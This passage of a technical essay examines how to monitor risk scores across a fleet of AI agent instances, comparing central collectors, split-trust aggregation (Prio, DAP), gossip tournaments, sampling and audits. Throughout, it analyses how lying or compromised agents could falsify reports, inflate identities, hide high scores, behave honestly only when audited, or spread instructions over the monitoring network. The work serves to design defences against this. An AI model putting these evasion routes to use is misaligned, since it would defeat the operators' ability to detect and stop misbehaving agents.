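| A gateway on another machine | Every action passes through the gateway | One bad gateway falsifies the scores of all its instances |
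| An attested program | The chip is secure and the approved code is correct | Incomplete records, or a bug in the approved code |

Attesting the host also doesn't show which model an agent is using if a company supplies that model over the internet. *AgentProv* (2026) describes how providers may silently replace an advertised model or serve a compressed version to save money. Earlier audits examined the model's text, but many serving systems discard the text when a model calls a tool, so *AgentProv* proposes probing how the model uses tools instead. A fleet operator could run such probes regularly, because an unannounced change of model could alter the behaviour of every instance at once.

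### Who may report

An attacker that can invent instances doesn't need to compromise real ones. In a fleet of 10,000 real instances, 102 invented ones that all report 1 are enough to set the 99th percentile. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. Douceur, whose 2002 paper named the attack, argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

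*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) recommends that servers authenticate the clients that send reports and limit how many each may send. It leaves authentication optional because some applications can't identify their users. Authentication is easier for a fleet operator, which starts every instance and can issue each one a certificate at launch.

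Relying on a certificate issuer brings back a trusted party, but with a smaller role than a central collector. The issuer never sees a score, and the fleet can finish a measurement while the issuer is offline. The issuer can still distort the result by creating fake identities. If 200 of 10,000 instances are above the alarm threshold, adding 10,000 fake instances that report 0 cuts the exceedance fraction from 2% to 1%. Publishing every certificate in a log that nobody can edit undetected would let others check the number of identities against, say, the bill for computing time.

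The launch system should issue the certificates, because an agent that could create identities for its helpers would gain votes by starting more of them. Certificates should expire after a few hours so that the member list closely matches the running instances. The operator needs this list to count silent instances, which bias the result if nobody notices them.

In a federation, each owner would probably issue certificates for its own agents. A dishonest owner could then certify agents that don't exist and dilute the tail of the shared distribution. The members could agree to cap the number of agents per owner, or publish one percentile per owner alongside the shared figure.

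### Whom a node asks

The tournaments rely on each node picking its peers uniformly at random. Suppose ten of 10,000 nodes lie, and other nodes contact each liar five times as often as any other node. The liars then supply about 0.5% of all answers, the same share as 50 liars would supply under uniform sampling. By the earlier estimate, that is enough to determine the result.

A node with a complete list of certificates can sample fairly by drawing a random position in the list and contacting the instance there. At 100 bytes per entry, the list for 10,000 instances takes up 1 megabyte, and after the first download a node only needs the changes. Nodes should draw the positions privately, because the proofs for the robust tournaments assume that the adversary can't predict which peers a node will contact in the current round.

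Without a shared membership list, nodes have to discover each other by gossip, and liars can try to fill other nodes' address books by advertising themselves more often than honest nodes do. Brahms, a protocol that Bortnikov and colleagues published in 2009, removes the advantage of repetition. Each node has several slots, each with its own random hash function that assigns a number to every identity. Of the identities the node has heard of, the slot holds the one with the lowest number. Hearing an identity again doesn't change its number, so when a node has heard of the whole fleet, ten liars among 10,000 nodes occupy about 0.1% of the slots.

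A node can still get a bad sample before it has heard of enough honest peers. Brahms therefore limits how many advertisements each node can send, and a node that receives suspiciously many in one round does not update its address book. Brahms does not protect against Sybil attacks, because an invented identity is as likely to fill a slot as a real one.

The slots also settle on fixed identities, but a node in the tournaments makes 44 requests to independent random peers. To choose those peers using slots, the node would need at least 44 slots and new hash functions for each scoring window. Handing out the list is simpler for a single owner.

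### What a report contains

A useful report takes up about 100 bytes, most of which is the signature.

| Field | Size in bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the instance | 16 | links the report to a certificate |
| Number of the time window | 4 | stops anyone from reusing an old report |
| Flagged actions, f(i) | 4 | gives the score together with the next field |
| Total actions, a(i) | 4 | allows weighting by action and a minimum number of actions |
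| Version of the scoring program | 4 | reveals scores that are not comparable |
| Signature | 64 | shows who made the report and that nobody has changed it |

A node that passes on another node's score has to include the original signature, so it can no longer make up a number and attribute it to an honest peer. Push-sum can't use this protection, because after the first round its messages contain mixtures of scores, and nobody has signed the mixtures.

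In a tournament, signatures give only limited protection against false reports. Ten liars can each sign a false score of 1, share the signed reports and return them in answer to every request, so they can still shift the result by about 20 ranks. But the final answer is signed, so if the fleet returns a 99th percentile of 1, the operator can look up which instance signed it and examine its log.

Signatures can also prove some lies, as in Byzantine agreement. If an instance signs two different scores for the same window, anyone who holds both can prove that it broke the rule of one report per window. The operator should check the cause before punishing the instance, because a host that restarts from an old backup may honestly compute a second report. This method can't catch an instance that sends the same false score to everyone.

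Message fields should have a fixed length and contain only numbers, and ordinary code should read them. A monitoring network connects every instance to every other. If the messages could contain text and a language model read them, one compromised agent could use the network to send instructions to the whole fleet.

### Splitting trust between servers

With signed reports, a central collector can't invent scores, but it can leave some out or publish a false percentile. It also sees every score. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system that hides individual scores from the small number of servers that add them up, as long as the servers' operators don't all collude.

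Suppose two servers are counting the instances with scores above 0.2. All arithmetic is modulo 10,007, a prime number larger than the fleet, so only the remainder after dividing by 10,007 matters. An instance above the threshold reports a 1 by sending a random number, say 6,314, to server A and 3,694 to server B. These add up to 10,008, which leaves a remainder of 1. Each number on its own is random and reveals nothing about the score. Each server adds up the numbers it has received and publishes its total. If 100 instances are above the threshold, the sum of the two totals leaves a remainder of 100.

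This simple version has a weakness like that of push-sum, because an instance can split 500 in the same way and neither server will notice. Prio therefore requires a proof that the hidden number is allowed. For a count, the hidden number x has to satisfy x · x = x, which is true only for 0 and 1. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. The instance draws two straight lines, f and g, which start at random heights at position 0 and both have height x at position 1.
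2. It multiplies the lines to get a curve h, which therefore has height x · x at position 1.
3. It splits the description of h and the two random heights between the servers.
4. The servers pick a random position and use their shares to check that f times g equals h there. They also check that the height of h at position 1 equals x. Neither check reveals x.

A false curve can agree with the product of the two lines at only a few positions, so it will almost certainly fail the check if there are many positions to choose from. These checks reject the report of a client that splits 500, and each client can change the count by at most one.

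The proof shows only that a report is well formed, so a false report can pass. Geoghegan and colleagues give the example of a user who spends 30 seconds on a task but reports 60, which passes if the permitted range is 0 to 60 seconds. Likewise, an instance with a risk score of 0.5 can submit a valid report of 0.

To let the servers estimate a percentile, each instance can send a list of counters, one per score bucket, with a proof that one counter is 1 and the rest are 0. The servers then obtain a histogram of the fleet. Barnes and colleagues list histograms and quantile estimates among the statistics that servers can compute this way. With the 461 fixed buckets described earlier, the histogram would give every quantile to within 1% of its value.

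Prio's overhead is modest. On five servers around the world, it processed reports 5.7 times more slowly than a system with no privacy protection, compared with 267 times more slowly for a system using conventional zero-knowledge proofs. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, close in size to the histogram, a client needed 26 milliseconds of computation and the servers took less than 2 milliseconds per report on average. At that speed, the servers would process 10,000 reports in under 20 seconds and a million in about half an hour.

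### The state of the standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, is turning this approach into a protocol called DAP. The working group has reached consensus on the October 2026 version by Geoghegan and colleagues, but the protocol is still a draft almost three years after the group's original target date for submitting it for approval.

DAP uses exactly two aggregation servers, a leader and a helper. Each client encrypts one share for each server and sends both to the leader, which can't read or alter the helper's share. The servers check the proofs together, add up their shares and send the encrypted totals to a collector, which combines them.

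Some of its privacy rules would affect a fleet monitor. The servers may count each report only once, and they must refuse late reports for a batch that the collector has already received. An operator who asked only for the number above 0.2 could not later get the number above 0.3 from the same reports, so it is better to collect the whole histogram the first time. The servers also release no results for batches below a minimum size, which would rule out figures for very small groups of instances.

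Invented clients threaten privacy as well as accuracy. A collector that submits all but one of the reports in a batch can subtract them from the total and learn the remaining score. Certificates prevent this only if both servers check them. The helper never communicates with clients directly, so each report has to include evidence of the client's identity for the helper to check.

### Correctness and privacy pull apart

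Splitting trust between two DAP servers protects the privacy of individual reports better than the accuracy of the total. As long as one server is honest, nobody learns an individual's report. But a single dishonest server can change the total by any amount, so the result is correct only if both are honest. An attacker who wants to hide a tail of 100 instances can take over either server and subtract 100 from its total.

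An operator who mainly fears a corrupted result can instead send signed reports to several ordinary collectors, say five, under different administrators. The collectors exchange and combine their lists. None can forge a report, and a single honest collector can preserve a report that the others dropped. Anyone who receives conflicting percentiles can request the signed lists and repeat the calculation.

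Suppose an attacker has an independent 1% chance of taking over each server, and every instance sends its report to every server.

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can falsify the result | Chance that the attacker sees the scores |
|---|---|---|
| One collector | 1% | 1% |
| Two DAP servers | about 2% | 0.01% |
| Five collectors with signed lists | practically zero | about 5% |

Assuming that the servers are independent makes both multi-server arrangements look better than they are. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if two servers store their data with the same cloud company, that company may be able to reconstruct every report. Similarly, if five collectors share an administrator's password, anyone who obtains it can access all five.

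Five signed lists for 10,000 instances total 5 megabytes per window. This arrangement seems the best of those considered here for a single owner that can already read its agents' logs. DAP is the more natural choice for a federation whose members won't reveal their scores.

A simpler way to protect privacy works with any of these systems. Each instance reports whether it is above the threshold but gives the wrong answer with a known probability, so no single answer proves anything. The collector then corrects for the expected number of wrong answers. If 100 of 10,000 instances are above the threshold and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the estimate has a typical error of about 37 instances, which is too large for this alarm. In a fleet of a million with the same proportion above the threshold, the typical error would be 375 on a count of 10,000, or less than 4%. This method gives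 weak privacy, because an instance that answers "no" is still very likely to be below the threshold.

### Compressed gossip or the full list

Gossip can also distribute the full list of signed reports. Every instance collects the reports it has not yet seen and passes them on until all instances have the whole list. Each then sorts the scores and reads off any percentile without a server.

With this method, a liar can't damage other instances' contributions as it could in the tournaments. Ten liars therefore shift the percentile by at most ten ranks instead of 20, and controlling the percentile takes 101 liars instead of about 50. Conflicting reports from the same instance soon end up in the same list, which exposes the liar. The list also shows which instances are silent, whereas push-sum could only count them. A liar can still send its report to a few peers just before the deadline, leaving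 honest instances with slightly different lists, but the resulting percentiles differ by at most one rank for each liar that does this.

The cost is the amount of data.

| | 10,000 instances | One million instances |
|---|---|---|
| Full list, per instance | 1 MB | 100 MB |
| Full list, whole fleet | 10 GB | 100 TB |
| Tournaments with signed scores, per instance | 4.4 kB | about the same |
| Tournaments with signed scores, whole fleet | 44 MB | about 4.4 GB |

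These figures count each report once per recipient and ignore duplicates and requests. One megabyte an hour is trivial for a machine that runs an AI agent. Even with a million instances, each needs only about 0.2 megabits a second to transfer the list in an hour. Checking the signatures at a tenth of a millisecond each would take one second for 10,000 reports and 100 seconds for a million. The total traffic of 100 terabytes is harder to justify. Transferring the list in a minute instead of an hour would require 60 times the speed.

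Compressed gossip is therefore worth its weaker guarantees only if the fleet is very large, its connections are slow or its windows are short. DUDDSketch, which averages whole histograms, saves much less data than the tournaments. With 461 buckets and a fleet of 10,000, each instance still receives about a fifth as much data as with the full list. DUDDSketch also provides no protection against liars.

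| Architecture | Who must be honest during the computation | Who sees individual scores | Cost for 10,000 instances | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central collector | the collector | the collector | 1 MB in total | one machine can fail or publish a false result |
| Two DAP servers | both servers | nobody, unless the two cooperate | under 20 seconds of server time | either server can falsify the total |
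| Tournaments with signed scores | all but a few instances | random peers see some of them | 44 MB in total | about 50 liars can determine the result |
| Full signed list | no particular instance | every instance | at least 10 GB in total | traffic and lack of privacy |

None of the four can expose a hundred risky instances that consistently report 0.

### How many reports to sample

If only the operator and a few outside observers need the figure, they can ask a random sample of instances for their signed reports. To estimate a small share p of a very large fleet to within a fraction r of its value, with 95% confidence, an observer needs about

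1.96² · (1 − p) / (p · r²)

reports. For an exceedance fraction of 1% and an error of a fifth (0.8% to 1.2%), that comes to about 9,500. In a smaller fleet, the sample is a substantial part of the whole and can be smaller.

| Permitted error in an exceedance fraction of 1% | Fleet of 10,000 | Fleet of a million | Very large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of its value | 1,320 | 1,519 | 1,521 |
| A fifth | 4,874 | 9,418 | 9,508 |
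| A tenth | 7,918 | 36,639 | 38,032 |

Sampling makes little sense for 10,000 instances, because the observer would have to ask half of them and could just as well ask all. It is attractive for a million, because the 9,400 reports take up less than a megabyte, compared with 100 megabytes for the full list. A lie in one report also can't spread, because instances don't pass the reports on. Liars still shift the estimate by their share of the fleet, and sampled instances that don't answer widen the range of possible results.

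If every instance in a large fleet needs the result, five observers could each take a sample and send out a signed estimate, and each instance could use the median of the five. Gossip among all the instances is necessary only if they can't agree on a small group of observers, most of them honest.

### How many reports to audit

An audit compares a report with an independent record of what the instance did, such as the gateway's log. Few instances report high scores, so auditors can check all of them. If 100 of 10,000 instances report scores above 0.2, auditing those 100 will expose every instance that falsely reported a high score to cause an alarm. Instances that hide high scores are among the other 9,900, which auditors have to sample at random.

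If a share β of the fleet lies, the probability that m random audits find no lie is (1 − β)^m. It falls below 5% when

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − β).

For β = 0.005, m is 598, so about 600 clean audits support the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.5% of instances lie. In a fleet of 10,000, that means fewer than 50 liars, and 50 could determine the result of a tournament.

| Share of liars to rule out | Number in a fleet of 10,000 | Clean audits needed |
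|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6,000 | 4 |
| 2% | 200 | 149 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 |

(The last figure is for a very large fleet. Auditors who never pick the same instance twice need about 2,600 in a fleet of 10,000.)

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every lie. If they detect only half of the lies they examine, they need twice as many audits. If the independent record has the same gap as the original, no number of audits will be enough. Auditors also have to choose instances unpredictably and after the reports have been submitted. Otherwise, an instance could report honestly only when it expects an inspection.

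A clean result applies only to the period it covers. If the operator installs a new model the next morning, yesterday's 600 audits are no evidence about today's reports. The table suggests a small routine audit for faults that hit the whole fleet at once. If a fault makes 60% of instances lie, five random audits every hour would have a 99% chance of detecting it in the first hour. They would be nearly useless for finding ten lying instances, which takes a much larger audit.

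### What happens after an alarm

The operator should decide in advance how to treat results that are close to the limit. If c instances report scores above the threshold, the earlier limits for k false reports and m silent instances together put the true number between

c − k and c + k + m.

With ten possible liars, 15 silent instances and an alarm limit of 100, the outcomes look like this:

| Reports above 0.2 | Possible true number | Response |
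|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 to 85 | no alarm |
| 95 | 85 to 120 | audit before deciding |
| 130 | 120 to 155 | alarm, whoever is lying |

An automatic shutdown would be easy to sabotage, because when the fleet is near the limit that triggers it, a few false reports could stop every instance. A sensible plan begins with steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as making payments wait for confirmation. The operator would permanently stop instances only after an audit and after saving their logs.

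An operator with the full list or a central collector can read the names of the risky instances. After a tournament, the operator must rely on each host's scoring program to send a signed report if its instance scores above the percentile, which misses any instance with a corrupted program. With DAP, the operator would have to ask instances to identify themselves in the same way, which gives up some of the privacy the protocol was meant to provide.

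Spreading the result through the fleet gives each host a copy, so a supervising program on the host can restrict its agent even if the operator's own systems are down. The agent itself should not see the result, because it could use the current 99th percentile to judge how far it can go without standing out.

After the operator stops an instance, the monitor should keep that instance's last score in the published figure for a while and mark it as stopped, so that the shutdown alone doesn't make the fleet look healthier.

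### The nearest prototypes

No published system appears to combine these parts to measure the worst behaviour in a fleet of AI agents. Two projects from other areas closely resemble individual parts.

*AutoPilot* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for groups of servers that have to agree on the order of transactions although some of them may lie. The system learns to adjust the servers' settings, such as how long to wait for slow votes, while they are running. It learns from performance measurements that the servers share through a protocol designed to give all honest servers the same data, even when others send forged or conflicting reports. AutoPilot reduced delays by 49.8% compared with the default settings. When attackers falsified the shared measurements, it did between 27.6% and 281.8% better than a version without the protocol.

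This is the closest existing example of decentralised monitoring in which some participants lie, and it shows that protecting against them matters in practice. However, it measures speed, and the preliminary experiments that motivated the design used only four or ten servers. Protocols in which every server votes on everything become resource-intensive long before a group reaches 10,000 members.

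ETHGlobal's *Whisper Network*, a hackathon project, applies gossip to AI agents. According to its developers, every node holds a full copy of a task list, which the nodes update by gossip. The network auctions each request to the cheapest provider. If that node fails during a task, the others detect the failure within seconds and a backup takes over. The shared list plays the same role as a full list of risk reports would, but the system monitors only whether a node is alive. It can detect a dead node because the node stops responding, but it would miss a misbehaving node that keeps answering.

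A few hundred agents would be enough for a first test of a real fleet monitor, which would compare a scoring program on each host with a gateway's log. The experimenters would falsify some reports and make some agents misbehave. A second experiment could run the sampling and tournament methods on simulated scores at the full scale of 10,000 agents, with liars that try each of the strategies described above. Together, the two experiments would replace the assumed values of β and k with measured ones, at least for the faults the experimenters included.
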